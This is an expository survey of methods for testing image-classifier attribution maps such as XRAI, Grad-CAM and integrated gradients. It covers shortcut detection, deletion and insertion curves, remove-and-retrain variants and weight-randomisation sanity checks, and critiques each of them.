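XRAI and Grad-CAM generally marked similar areas but sometimes differed in how far the marked area extended and how severe it appeared. Some of the difference may come from the display, because the 70th-percentile cut applied to the XRAI overlays, and the methods also get their borders in different ways. Lee and colleagues had no outlines of the true abnormalities and called the exercise exploratory, so it can't show which map was better where the two differed.

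### Pooling region scores over many images

A watermark may rank second in one photograph by chance, but a consistently high rank over hundreds of photographs is less likely to be an accident. Pixel maps are difficult to pool because the same feature appears in different places in different images. Hinns and Martens avoid this problem by naming the regions. Their Segment Attribution Tables use a segmentation model, DINO-X, that finds parts of an image from words such as "eyes" or "hooves". Each part gets its average attribution, the same quantity as XRAI's density, and the table averages the values or ranks for each name over all the images.

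When VGG16, an older convolutional network, classified 100 photographs of Chihuahuas, the eyes ranked highest, followed by other parts of the face. In a second experiment, Hinns and Martens trained one network on photographs of people in which each action was paired with a setting, such as climbing with rock walls, and another on a more varied mixture. For each network, they made one table each for climbing, diving and fishing. The person ranked first in only one of the six tables, but the network with the more varied training gave the person more weight for all three actions and generally gave less to rock, water and sea.

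In their most informative experiment, they put watermarks in random corners of zebra photographs and trained networks to tell zebras from horses. The share of watermarked zebras in the training data varied between networks. The tables showed that the watermark had a strong influence once this share reached about 15%. Accuracy was little help in detecting the problem until the share passed 25%, when the accuracy gap between watermarked and clean test images was 3.6 percentage points. As the share rose further, the gap grew to 50 points, and the network labelled every clean image a horse. Over the same range, the watermark's average rank improved only from about 2.3 to 1.5, so the rank was useful for detecting the problem early but was a poor measure of its severity.

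These tables also hide some information. Hinns and Martens average the signed attributions in a segment and then drop the sign, so strong evidence against a class ranks as high as strong evidence for it. They also put "watermark" on the list of parts to find in the zebra experiment. DINO-X can choose segments without a list, but a shortcut it doesn't detect will have no row in the table.

A table of average ranks can hide a rare feature, depending on how it treats images that lack the feature. Suppose a table has 12 names, and a watermark appears in 10 of 100 images and ranks first in each of those 10. Averaging over only those images gives it a rank of 1. For their significance tests, Hinns and Martens instead rank a missing segment last, which makes the average over all 100 images 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 12 = 10.9. They therefore print both ranks in their diagrams, along with the number of images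 that contain each segment.

A high score for a watermark doesn't prove that the model learned to use it. In *Feature salience* (2026), Clark, Oliveira and colleagues trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same photographs. One version had a translucent watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, another had it on half of each, and the third had none. The networks trained on the first version learned the shortcut, since their AUC (where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark no longer indicated the class.

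Five attribution methods, including IG, gave the watermarked area about twice the average attribution in all three groups. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained 64% of the variation in IG's score, and whether the network had trained with an informative or uninformative watermark explained only 2%. Clark and colleagues conclude that the maps mainly reflect how conspicuous a feature is.

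That conclusion may be somewhat too strong. A watermark can disturb a network that has never seen one, and a faithful map should then mark it. The networks trained without watermarks performed slightly worse on watermarked images. The baseline may also have contributed to the IG result. When Clark and colleagues reversed the colour coding, so that bright pixels had low values, IG gave the watermark less attribution than before in networks trained with it. An all-zero baseline would have this effect, because it is black under the usual coding and white under the reversed one. The study didn't include XRAI, whose pair of baselines should reduce this bias and which uses signed sums rather than the absolute values in this experiment.

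Models are best compared on the same images. In the zebra experiment, the watermark was equally conspicuous for every network, so training must have changed its rank.

Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, build such a comparison into a method called OSCAR. It uses the model under audit, a reference model trained for the same task on balanced data, and a third model that predicts the suspected shortcut, such as a person's gender. The procedure has four steps:

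1. Divide every test image into the same regions, and rank them by average attribution for each model.
2. Take each region's median rank over all the images.
3. Subtract from the audited model's ranks, and from the gender model's, whatever a linear fit to the reference model's ranks predicts.
4. Correlate what is left.

If $z_{A,r}$ and $z_{G,r}$ are the standardised remainders for region $r$ in the audited and gender models, the correlation over $n$ regions is

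$$\rho = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{r=1}^{n} z_{A,r}\,z_{G,r}$$

A high value means that the audited model departs from the reference in the same places as the gender model does. OSCAR displays the rescaled products $z_{A,r}\,z_{G,r}$ as a map of where the shortcut lies. Two negative numbers also have a positive product, so a bright region may be one that both models rank unusually high or one that both rank unusually low.

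In one experiment, the audited model had to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities. Its training data had 4,975 blond women, 4,975 men who weren't blond, and only 25 examples of each exception. With ResNet-50, the correlation was 0.96 or 0.97, depending on how the images were divided. It was 0.90 to 0.92 for a chest X-ray task and 0.89 for brain scans, with the patient's sex as the shortcut in both. As Achara and colleagues added exceptions to the training data, the correlation fell below zero for the celebrity photographs and towards zero for the X-rays.

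Achara and colleagues argue that regions suit this purpose better than pixels because averaging smooths out noise and ranking removes differences in scale. The correlations were stable when they retrained the models from different starting points. Their significance test is less convincing because it shuffles the regions as if they were independent. A Grad-CAM map from ResNet-50 has only 49 cells per photograph, but they divided each photograph into at least 64 regions. Neighbouring regions therefore share much of their information, so the test probably overstates the certainty of the result.

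Changing the model gives stronger evidence. Achara and colleagues used the maps to weaken the shortcut regions in the network's last feature maps and strengthen the task-related ones. The table gives the percentage accuracy for the worst-performing of the four combinations of label and gender (or sex). The shuffled masks have the same weights in the wrong places.

| Task and network | No mask | OSCAR mask | Shuffled masks, average |
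|---|---|---|---|
| Hair colour, ResNet-50 | 20.8 | 74.8 | 21.1 |
| Hair colour, InceptionV3 | 17.2 | 38.0 | 27.1 |
| Chest X-ray, ResNet-50 | 25.9 | 30.3 | 21.2 |
| Chest X-ray, InceptionV3 | 34.6 | 33.4 | 26.1 |

For hair colour, the location of the mask clearly mattered, so the maps had marked something the network used. The X-ray results are much weaker, perhaps because signs of a patient's sex are spread across the chest and the disease has no fixed position.

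OSCAR assumes that the images are roughly aligned, so that a given region covers the same part of the face or chest in every image. It would probably miss a watermark that moves from corner to corner, which Segment Attribution Tables can find. But OSCAR can work with cues that people can't see or name, if the images are labeled for the suspected attribute.

### Reading the two maps together

For a single image, an analyst can work through the maps in this order:

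1. Write down the class score, the baseline scores and the sum of all attributions. If the sum is small, even the top region is weak evidence.
2. Display the signed pixel map and the region map for the same class, at the same size, and draw the segment borders over both.
3. For each leading region, note its area, sum and density. Then find where its attributions lie in the pixel map, since they may be spread evenly, follow the outline or come from one small spot.
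4. Look in the pixel map for lines, letters or other compact shapes that have no region of their own. Outline any such shape tightly by hand and compute its density without dilation.
5. Display the region map at several thresholds, such as 5%, 20% and 30%, and look at the regions with negative sums separately.
6. If a suspicious feature appears, check whether it also scores highly in other images, and compare the result with a model that had no chance to learn it.
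7. Record the baselines, segmentation and display settings with the maps, in keeping with Sarpong and Commey's advice on reporting assumptions, and treat the finding as a hypothesis until a change to the image confirms it.

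## Testing a map by altering the image

If a map ranks the snow behind a husky above the dog, hiding the snow should change the "wolf" score more than hiding the dog does. Most tests of faithfulness extend this check to a whole ranking by removing or restoring parts of an image in order of attribution and tracking the classifier's output. On the test that Kapishnikov and colleagues designed, XRAI scores far above integrated gradients (IG) and about level with Grad-CAM. However, the shape of a map can affect its score regardless of which parts of the image the classifier uses, so XRAI's lead over IG is weaker evidence of faithfulness than it looks.

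### Deletion and insertion

An insertion test has four steps:

1. Rank the pixels by attribution, highest first.
2. Run the classifier on an image with no content, such as an all-black one.
3. Restore the next few per cent of the pixels and run the classifier again.
4. Repeat until the photograph is complete, and compute the area under the curve of class score against the share of pixels restored.

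A deletion test goes the other way. It starts from the photograph and removes the highest-ranked pixels first, so a smaller area is better.

Yang, Wang and Bilgic (2023), in *IDGI*, restore 5% of the pixels at a time. In one version they divide each score by the photograph's own score, so that the curve ends at 1. Suppose one map gives normalised scores of 0, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 and 1 at equal steps, and another gives 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1. Averaging the two ends of each step gives the areas:

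$$\tfrac{1}{4}(0.30 + 0.70 + 0.85 + 0.95) = 0.70, \qquad \tfrac{1}{4}(0.10 + 0.35 + 0.65 + 0.90) = 0.50$$

The map with 0.70 is better because it restores most of the decisive pixels in the first quarter.

The two tests can give different results without either being wrong. If a classifier needs both grey fur and snow to predict "wolf", the deletion curve drops sharply as soon as one of them is removed, but the insertion curve stays at 0 until both are restored. If either feature is enough, the insertion curve rises sharply as soon as one is restored, and the deletion curve barely changes until both are removed. Averaging the areas under the two curves would hide this difference.

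*Making the Classification Explanation Faithful to the Confidence Score* points out that both tests mainly measure whether the top-ranked regions support the class. In the photograph of a cat and a dog, the best insertion order restores the cat first and the dog last. The "cat" score then stays near 1.0 for most of the curve, although the full photograph scores only 0.6. A large area under the curve shows that the map found the evidence for the cat, but not that it explains why the score is 0.6.

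A related measure multiplies the image by the map, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and records how far the class score drops. A map that is close to 1 everywhere gets a nearly perfect result because it leaves the image almost unchanged. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) cites a deliberately wrong map, Fake-CAM, that outperforms leading methods on existing measures.

### Performance information curves

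The performance information curve (PIC) is an insertion test that starts from a blurred image and uses file size in place of the number of pixels. Kapishnikov and colleagues chose blur because a plain mask has a sharp border that can itself affect the classifier. The procedure is:

1. Blur the photograph heavily.
2. Restore the top-ranked pixels at a series of thresholds. Each result looks like a photograph with one area in focus.
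3. Compress each result without loss in the WebP format, and divide its file size by that of the compressed original. This ratio is the information level.
4. Group the results for the whole dataset by information level, and plot the classifier's performance in each group.

The accuracy information curve (AIC) plots the share of images that the classifier labels correctly. The softmax information curve (SIC) plots the median ratio of a partly restored copy's softmax score to the original photograph's score. If the original scores 0.90 and the copy scores 0.72, the ratio is 0.8. Yang and colleagues' version uses a blur radius of 20 pixels, 25 thresholds and 100 groups. PAIR's library includes code for the curves.

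The table gives the areas that Kapishnikov and colleagues reported in 2019 for ImageNet photographs. Higher is better.

| Map | ResNet50 SIC | Inception SIC | ResNet50 AIC | Inception AIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XRAI | 0.749 | 0.720 | 0.728 | 0.727 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.760 | 0.703 | 0.727 | 0.724 |
| IG, four random baselines | 0.623 | 0.595 | 0.636 | 0.638 |
| IG, black and white baselines | 0.575 | 0.601 | 0.579 | 0.634 |
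| IG, black baseline | 0.515 | 0.530 | 0.527 | 0.576 |
| Gradient | 0.521 | 0.480 | 0.532 | 0.543 |
| Edge detector | 0.473 | 0.403 | 0.552 | 0.514 |
| Random | 0.445 | 0.278 | 0.473 | 0.401 |
| Gradient × input | 0.315 | 0.298 | 0.392 | 0.409 |

XRAI improves on IG with a black baseline by a large margin, between 0.15 and 0.23 across the four columns. Part of this gain comes from adding a white baseline, but grouping the pixels into regions accounts for 62% to 74% of it. On ResNet50, the white baseline raises the SIC area by 0.060, and the regions raise it by another 0.174.

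XRAI's lead over Grad-CAM is small, and it does not hold in every comparison. Grad-CAM has the larger SIC area on ResNet50, although the caption to the paper's curves describes XRAI as outperforming all other methods. XRAI leads in the other three comparisons by 0.017, 0.001 and 0.003, and the table has no margins of error.

On ResNet50, a control that never uses the classifier, an edge detector, has a higher AIC area than IG with a black baseline (0.552 against 0.527), though a lower SIC area. Gradient × input does worse on the same network than another control, a random map, which still scores 0.445, or 59% of XRAI's score.

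### Does file size favour regions?

Kapishnikov and colleagues considered plotting performance against the restored area, but objected that this heavily penalises connected regions, because a grainy map can spread a small number of pixels over much of the image. Pixels along edges also convey more than pixels in smooth areas, so a sketch of a cat is easier to recognise than a patch of its fur with the same number of pixels. Using compressed file size instead of area accounts for this difference, since smooth areas compress well.

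But scattering the restored pixels also increases the file size. Suppose a map restores 5% of a 224 by 224 photograph, about 2,500 pixels. If they are scattered at random, even an ideal compressor needs about 1.8 kilobytes just to record which pixels are sharp, or nearly 6 bits for each. If they form a 50 by 50 square, its position and size take three bytes. A pixel in a connected patch is also easier to predict from its neighbours, so it takes fewer bits to store. At the same information level, a region map can therefore restore more of the photograph than a pixel map.

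The results fit this pattern. The two maps made of connected areas, XRAI and Grad-CAM, both score above 0.70, and no other map scores above 0.64. This could be because regions are more faithful or because the test favours connected maps. None of the controls in the table distinguishes between these explanations. A suitable control would rank XRAI's own segments at random.

One of the paper's arguments for file size is that people find cluttered displays harder to read. This is a good reason to show people regions, but it is not evidence of what the classifier used.

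Yang and colleagues replaced file size with MS-SSIM (multi-scale structural similarity), which measures how alike two images look on a scale from 0 to 1. They did this because few partly restored images have a low information level when measured by file size, which makes the low end of the curve erratic. MS-SSIM spreads the images more evenly. The change greatly affects how the methods rank. The table shows on how many of Yang and colleagues' 11 networks Blur IG and Guided IG outperformed plain IG, with normalised scores used for the insertion test.

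| Test | Blur IG ahead of IG | Guided IG ahead of IG |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion into a black image | 0 of 11 | 9 of 11 |
| SIC by file size | 11 of 11 | 1 of 11 |
| SIC by MS-SSIM | 5 of 11 | 11 of 11 |

Whether Blur IG or IG comes out ahead depends on the test. The two SIC rows use the same partly restored images and differ only in the horizontal axis. The insertion test also starts from a black image, which is IG's baseline here, while SIC starts from a blurred image, as Blur IG does.

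IDGI, the method Yang and colleagues proposed, fared better. It divides the change in score at each step of the path in proportion to the squared gradients, and it improved IG, Blur IG and Guided IG on every network in all three tests. That consistency makes the improvement more convincing than a single test would. Yang and colleagues didn't include XRAI, so they didn't check whether its lead over IG holds across the same tests.

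Scores from different papers aren't comparable, even when the metrics have the same name. For IG with a black baseline on ResNet50-V2, Kapishnikov and colleagues report an SIC area of 0.515, while Yang and colleagues report 0.077. Yang and colleagues used only photographs that the network classified correctly, and the blur and group settings probably differ too.

A measure also becomes less useful once methods optimise it. *Greedy PIG* (2023) builds on the idea behind SIC. It defines a good attribution as one whose top features keep the class score high, then searches for such a ranking. Like the greedy searches over regions, this method should do well on insertion tests because it is designed to optimise what they measure. *Greedy PIG* acknowledges that its definition doesn't suit a user who wants redundant features to get equal scores.

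### Images unlike the training data

As with the masking methods, the class score may fall because of the filled hole itself rather than because of what it hides. This is called the out-of-distribution problem because the altered images are unlike the training data. It affects every test described so far.

Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, found that a plain removal test sometimes rated completely random maps above maps that matched the known answer. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) argues that deletion and insertion rankings are highly sensitive to what replaces the removed pixels. One response is to average results over several fills, as *Learn to Rank* (2026) does with black, the mean colour and blur. The average depends less on any one fill, but it can hide the fact that a method outperforms others with blur and does worse than them with black.

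*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced remove and retrain (ROAR), which uses a new classifier instead of the original. ROAR computes a map for every training and test image, replaces the top-ranked 10% of pixels (or 30%, or 50%) in each with a fixed value, and trains a new network on the altered training images. Because the network was trained on altered images, their unusual appearance alone should no longer lower its accuracy. If its accuracy on the altered test images is low, the removed pixels contained information that the task needs.

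Training varies from run to run, so ROAR repeats it five times for each setting. Comparing eight methods at three removal levels requires training 120 networks and computing maps for the entire dataset.

ROAR can also give a bad score to a map that is faithful to the original network, because it measures the accuracy of a retrained one. Suppose every wolf photograph shows both grey fur and snow, and the classifier uses only the snow. A faithful map marks the snow, and ROAR removes it. The new network then learns to use the fur, so accuracy stays high and the map gets a bad score. The 2018 paper acknowledges that accuracy might not fall until every redundant feature is gone.

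### What the shape of the hole gives away

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, identified a further problem with retraining. Suppose the task is to tell whether an object is on the left or the right. A good map marks the object, so ROAR cuts a hole on that side, and the retrained network can infer the answer from the hole's position.

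Real datasets have the same leak. Rong and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on the masks alone, with no pixel values, for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. It reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with about 85% for full images. Their analysis splits the information that a filled image $x'$ contains about the class $C$ into three terms, where $M$ is the mask:

$$I(x';C) = I(C;x'\mid M) + I(C;M) - I(C;M\mid x')$$

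The test should measure $I(C;x'\mid M)$, the information in the remaining pixels once the mask is known. $I(C;M)$ is the information in the mask's shape, and $I(C;M\mid x')$ is the information the mask adds once the filled image is known. If all removed pixels have one fixed colour, anyone can reconstruct the mask from the filled image, so $I(C;M\mid x')$ is zero and $I(C;M)$ counts in full.

Their remedy, remove and debias (ROAD), makes the removed pixels harder to detect. It replaces each one with a weighted average of its eight neighbours (1/6 for each direct neighbour and 1/12 for each diagonal one) and adds a little noise. Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, it solves for all their values together as a system of equations.

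Rong and colleagues ranked eight methods by removing the most important pixels first, then compared that ranking with the one they got by removing the least important first. The rank correlation was −0.01 with a fixed fill and 0.61 with the new fill. Retraining also made little difference to the rankings with the new fill (correlations of 0.84 and 0.94), so ROAD skips retraining. Testing one method took 33 seconds instead of 3,903.

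ROAD may suit region maps less well. Rong and colleagues trained a network to spot filled pixels, and it had trouble when the removed pixels were scattered at random. In the middle of a 50 by 50 pixel hole, however, the nearest real pixel is about 25 pixels away, so the fill becomes a smooth patch that a network could easily recognise.

Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found that a mask's shape affects its ROAR result even when the shape contains no information about the class. They ran ROAR on CUB-200, a collection of bird photographs, with two kinds of random mask. The table gives the accuracy after retraining. Under ROAR, lower accuracy is better.

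| Share of image removed | Scattered random pixels | One random rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
| 30% | 72.7% | 43.8% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| 70% | 67.7% | 17.1% |
| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

A network can infer scattered missing pixels from the pixels around them, but a missing rectangle may cover a whole bird. ROAR therefore rates a random rectangle as a far better explanation than random pixels, although neither depends on the classifier.

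Song and colleagues then blurred real attribution maps before testing them. Blurring lowered the average accuracy in 76 of 81 comparisons with ROAR and in 78 of 81 with ROAD. Grad-CAM's maps, which are already smooth, gave inconclusive results. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had reported the same effect with its own method, whose result on CIFAR-10 improved to Grad-CAM's level after smoothing.

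The argument against rewarding blurring uses the data processing inequality, a theorem from information theory. It implies that a blur that uses only the map can't add information about the classifier. Song and colleagues also show that a map can improve its ROAR score while losing all information about the classifier. For example, images might have two pixels and a label that depends only on the first. If one classifier uses the first pixel and another uses the second, a faithful map marks a different pixel for each. A rule that always marks the first pixel gets a better ROAR score, though it produces the same map for both classifiers.

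The theorem also covers processing that uses the photograph as well as the map, including XRAI, so XRAI's map can't contain more information about the classifier than the pixel map it started from. It may still be a better ranking, just as averaging a hundred noisy readings gives a better estimate without adding information. Blurring could help for the same reason, so Song and colleagues' result doesn't prove that every gain from smoothing is spurious. But a higher score alone doesn't show whether smoothing reduced the noise or just gave the removed region a shape that scores better.

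### Keeping the top pixels and fine-tuning

Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, trace another distortion in ROAR to negative attributions. ROAR removes the highest-scoring pixels first, so pixels with strongly negative scores stay in the image. These pixels often lie on the object, because a feature that two breeds share can count against one of them. A retrained network can then learn the class from the pixels that remain.

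Cai and colleagues propose keeping the top-ranked pixels instead of removing them. Under ROAR, with 90% of the pixels removed, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and IG all did worse than random removal. When the test kept the top 10%, IG came first on all three datasets. Cai and colleagues consider this ranking right because it matches the theory behind the methods, but that reasoning is somewhat circular. They also fill missing pixels with IG's own baseline, which probably helps IG.

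To save time, they retrain only the network's last layer, on a tenth of the data. They run one test that keeps the top-ranked pixels and another that removes those with the largest absolute attributions, then measure the area between the two accuracy curves. On ImageNet, IG scored 21.5 with ResNet50 but only 3.3 with Swin-T, a vision transformer. IG combined with SmoothGrad scored 30.1 on both. XRAI scores regions by averaging plain IG scores, so on a transformer it may be averaging pixel scores that are little better than random.

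F-Fidelity, Zheng and colleagues' method, fine-tunes a copy of the classifier on images with random parts missing, without using any map. To test a map, it removes a random selection of the map's top pixels, but never removes more of the image than was missing during fine-tuning. The test images then resemble those the copy was trained on, and because the training masks are random, the copy can't learn to infer the class from their shape.

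Zheng and colleagues also evaluated the tests themselves. They replaced growing shares of a reasonable map with noise, producing a series of maps whose correct order from best to worst was known. The table shows how well each test recovered this order when it removed the top-ranked pixels. A value of 1 means the order was perfect, and −1 means it was fully reversed. R-Fidelity removes random selections as F-Fidelity does, but without fine-tuning.

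| Test | CIFAR-100, squared SmoothGrad | CIFAR-100, Grad-CAM | Tiny ImageNet, squared SmoothGrad | Tiny ImageNet, Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain removal | 0.68 | −0.81 | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| ROAR | 0.66 | −0.99 | 0.83 | −0.63 |
| R-Fidelity | 1.00 | −0.20 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| F-Fidelity | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

ROAR ranked the Grad-CAM maps for CIFAR-100 almost exactly backwards, with the noisiest first. This seems to conflict with Song and colleagues' finding that ROAR favours smooth maps. Information leaking through the mask may explain the result, since the hole left by masking with a clean Grad-CAM map shows where the object is, and noise blurs that clue. Whatever the cause, a map's shape can help or hurt its ranking, so no fixed correction for shape would work.

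When the tests removed the lowest-ranked pixels first, all four recovered the order perfectly in every column. Together with Cai and colleagues' results, this suggests that keeping the highest-ranked pixels is a safer test for images than removing them.

F-Fidelity also has limits. It tests a fine-tuned copy of the classifier, which may not use the same evidence as the original. Recognising which of two Grad-CAM maps has more noise is also easier than ranking Grad-CAM against XRAI, where nobody knows the correct order.

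### Whether the measures agree

*On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2024) ranked eight attribution methods on six convolutional networks and four datasets, removing either the most or the least important pixels first. The rankings often changed with the network, the dataset or the removal order, and were stable only across checkpoints of the same training run. ROAD did no better than simple fills on this wider range of networks and data, so the consistency that Rong and colleagues found may not extend far beyond their own set-up.

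Duan and colleagues combine the rankings by counting how often one method beats another. If the first method wins in a share $P$ of the settings, its score minus the other's is $\log\frac{P}{1-P}$, so winning three quarters of the time gives a lead of about 1.1. The combined score is a fairer summary than one result on one network, but it can't remove a bias that all the settings share. The benchmark doesn't include XRAI or vision transformers.

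*Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024) finds that tests with similar mechanisms rank methods similarly, while tests designed to fix the faults of others rank them quite differently. Agreement between deletion and another removal test is therefore only weak confirmation of a ranking. Sarpong and Commey cite earlier work in which the method ranked highest by one measure was often ranked lowest by another, and they recommend reporting several measures along with their disagreements. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) found that deletion, insertion and a third measure were poor predictors of whether maps help people.

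### A test protocol

These results suggest the following procedure for comparing XRAI with other maps on a particular classifier:

1. Choose the images, the class score and the maps before running any test. Include photographs that the classifier gets wrong, since engineers often need maps for those.
2. Add controls that ignore the classifier: random pixels, an edge map, a map of distance from the image's centre, and XRAI's own segments in about 20 random orders.
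3. Include the pixel map that XRAI started from, both unchanged and blurred. If the blurred version does as well as XRAI, the segments add little beyond smoothing.
4. For region maps, remove or restore whole regions and record the exact area. All pixels in a region are tied, so a fixed step of 5% would cut some regions arbitrarily.
5. Run both deletion and insertion with black, mean-colour and blurred fills, and report each result separately.
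6. Plot the insertion curves against area, file size and MS-SSIM.
7. Fine-tune a copy of the classifier on images with random holes, some of them as large as XRAI's regions, and repeat the main comparison on it.
8. Resample the images to get a margin of error for each difference between two maps.

The margin of error matters most for close comparisons such as XRAI against Grad-CAM. If the difference in score between two maps has a standard deviation of 0.2 across images, 400 images give a standard error of 0.01, which is too large to detect a lead of 0.003. Reducing the standard error to 0.0015, half that lead, would take about 18,000 images.

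Restoring segments in random order shows how much of XRAI's score comes from using connected segments instead of scattered pixels. Suppose random pixels score 0.45, randomly ordered segments 0.60 and XRAI 0.75. Half of XRAI's advantage over random pixels would then come from restoring connected segments, and half from ranking them by attribution. If the randomly ordered segments scored 0.74, the ranking would contribute almost nothing, however good the map looked.

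## Testing a map against random weights and known answers

Deletion and insertion tests alter the image but not the classifier. Two other kinds of test avoid using images with missing parts. A randomisation test replaces the classifier's learned weights with random numbers and checks that the map changes. A planted-answer test uses a task that researchers design so that they know what a good classifier has to rely on.

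XRAI has a mixed record on tests with random weights. In a study of chest X-rays, it located disease better than seven other methods, but it failed the random-weights test because its maps changed too little. XRAI's fixed segments may account for much of that failure, but the study lacked the control needed to measure their effect.

### Replacing the learned weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues reasoned that a map can't help anyone debug a model if it looks the same for a trained network and an untrained one. Their main test randomises the weights of the last layer, then the last two, and so on until every layer is random, and compares the map at each stage with the trained network's map.

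A second test trains a network on shuffled labels, which it has to memorise. The network reaches over 95% accuracy on the training images but does no better than chance on new ones. If its maps match those of a network trained on the correct labels, the maps can't show how the images relate to their labels.

Adebayo and colleagues ran the tests on Inception v3 with ImageNet photographs and on small networks with images of digits and clothing. Maps from the plain gradient and Grad-CAM changed as they should, but those from guided backpropagation barely changed under random weights. This raises doubts about SWAG, a region method that uses guided backpropagation for its pixel scores.

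The integrated gradients (IG) and gradient × input maps of a junco, a small bird, still showed the bird's shape after several blocks of the network were given random weights. Their rank correlation with the original maps stayed high when the maps used absolute values, but with signed values it fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

For example, suppose 80% of an image is black, and two maps multiply the pixel values by unrelated random gradients. Both maps are zero on the black pixels and non-zero everywhere else, so the rank correlation of their absolute values is about 0.98. With signs kept, the correlation is zero, because the non-black pixels are positive or negative at random in each map.

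*A Note about* (Sundararajan and Taly, 2018), a reply to an earlier workshop paper by Adebayo's group, defended IG on these grounds. According to Binder and colleagues, IG passes the test when the maps keep their signs. Signed maps are more relevant to XRAI, which adds up signed attributions.

Edges can also make the maps of random and trained networks look similar. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network with a single convolutional layer, where the gradient at a pixel depends only on which ReLU units are active in the surrounding 3 by 3 patch. The pattern of active units is constant across an even surface and changes at an edge. A random network of this kind therefore produces a map that resembles an edge drawing, and a trained network's map may look similar only because it also follows the edges in the photograph.

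### Problems with the test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the result depends on the task. If a picture contains only a digit, the correct map marks the digit, and a random network's map may well mark it too. The two maps would then be similar even if the method were perfect.

They therefore built tasks in which the correct map should differ from a random network's. In one, they joined two small photographs, the first from a group of classes that included espresso and the second from a group that included baboon, and labeled the pair with the class of the first photograph. A ResNet18 fine-tuned on these pairs had an accuracy of about 0.77. In the examples shown, its guided backpropagation maps marked only the espresso, while those of a random network marked both pictures.

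Guided backpropagation maps can therefore depend on the model's weights, but on ordinary photographs of one centred object they did look the same with random weights. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test is a weak requirement, since both methods they examined pass it on their tasks.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network*, found a fault in how the test measures similarity. Many versions use SSIM (structural similarity), which compares two maps $A$ and $B$ one small window at a time:

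$$\mathrm{SSIM} = \frac{2\mu_A\mu_B + C_1}{\mu_A^2 + \mu_B^2 + C_1}\cdot\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2}$$

Here $\mu$ is a window's mean, $\sigma^2$ its variance and $\sigma_{AB}$ the covariance of the two maps. The constants are usually 0.0001 and 0.0009 for maps that run from 0 to 1. Two maps of pure noise with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1 have no covariance, so their SSIM is about 0.0009 / 0.0209 = 0.04. Neither map contains any information, but lower is better on this test, so a method can pass because its maps are noisy.

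Binder and colleagues also question the order of randomisation. While only the top layers are random, the network still has the form $g(\phi(x))$, where $\phi$ is the trained lower part and $g$ is the random upper part. If $\phi$ does not depend on a pixel, neither does the whole network, so a faithful map should give that pixel zero both before and after the top layers are randomised.

Strong activations in the trained part of the network also tend to stay influential after randomisation. If the activations in one group are ten times as strong as those in another group of the same size, and the weights are random and normally distributed, the weaker group contributes more in magnitude only about 6% of the time. In a ResNet-34, skip connections carry signals around the randomised layer, and the logits before and after randomisation remained clearly correlated, so a map that changed completely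 would misrepresent such a network.

In the same paper, guided backpropagation did substantially better than the gradient, gradient × input and IG when the researchers replaced high-scoring patches with blurred ones. Tests that alter images have biases of their own, so this doesn't establish that guided backpropagation is faithful. But it is a good reason to follow Binder and colleagues' advice to use randomisation only to check whether the weights affect a map at all, not to rank methods by the size of the effect.

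### Later versions of the test

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, propose two repairs to the randomization test. The first averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the image before computing SSIM, much as SmoothGrad does. This raised the similarity scores of gradient methods strongly, so noise had made them look better on the test. But the largest gap between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18, so noise was not the main reason the methods differed.

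The second repair drops the comparison between maps. It sorts the attributions into bins and computes the entropy of the resulting histogram, once for the trained network ($e$) and once for a fully random one ($\hat e$):

$$q = \frac{\xi(\hat e) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}, \qquad \xi = -\sum_b p_b \log p_b$$

Here $p_b$ is the share of pixels in bin $b$. A random network should give a more disordered map, so $q$ should be positive. No method consistently scored best across the networks and datasets.

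This version works poorly for region maps. In the earlier 100-pixel example, the four regions covered 10, 30, 40 and 20 pixels, so the entropy is 1.28 as long as their scores fall in different bins. If random weights swapped the scores so that the background outranked the beak, the entropy would still be 1.28 and $q$ would be 0, so the test would not detect the change in ranking.

Region methods can also pass randomisation tests. *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* (2021), whose method scores an image in successively smaller blocks, randomised every weight of a simple network trained on synthetic images. All the methods it compared passed, because their maps lost their structure. The maps were judged by eye and the images were simple, so the result is weak evidence of how the methods would behave on photographs.

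### The argument that XRAI inherits from IG

Kapishnikov and colleagues argue that XRAI must depend on the model because it works on IG's output, which itself depends on the model. They cite Sundararajan and Taly for IG's dependence on the model. They also show IG maps, computed with black and white baselines, for two digit classifiers, one trained on correct labels and one on random labels. The map marks the digit for the first classifier and looks random for the second.

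The conclusion doesn't follow, because a segment's sum can stay the same when its pixel attributions change. Suppose a segment has two pixels with attributions of +0.08 and −0.09 for the trained network, and −0.05 and +0.04 for a random one. Both pixels have opposite signs in the two maps, but the segment's sum is −0.01 in each case, so XRAI would treat the two networks alike.

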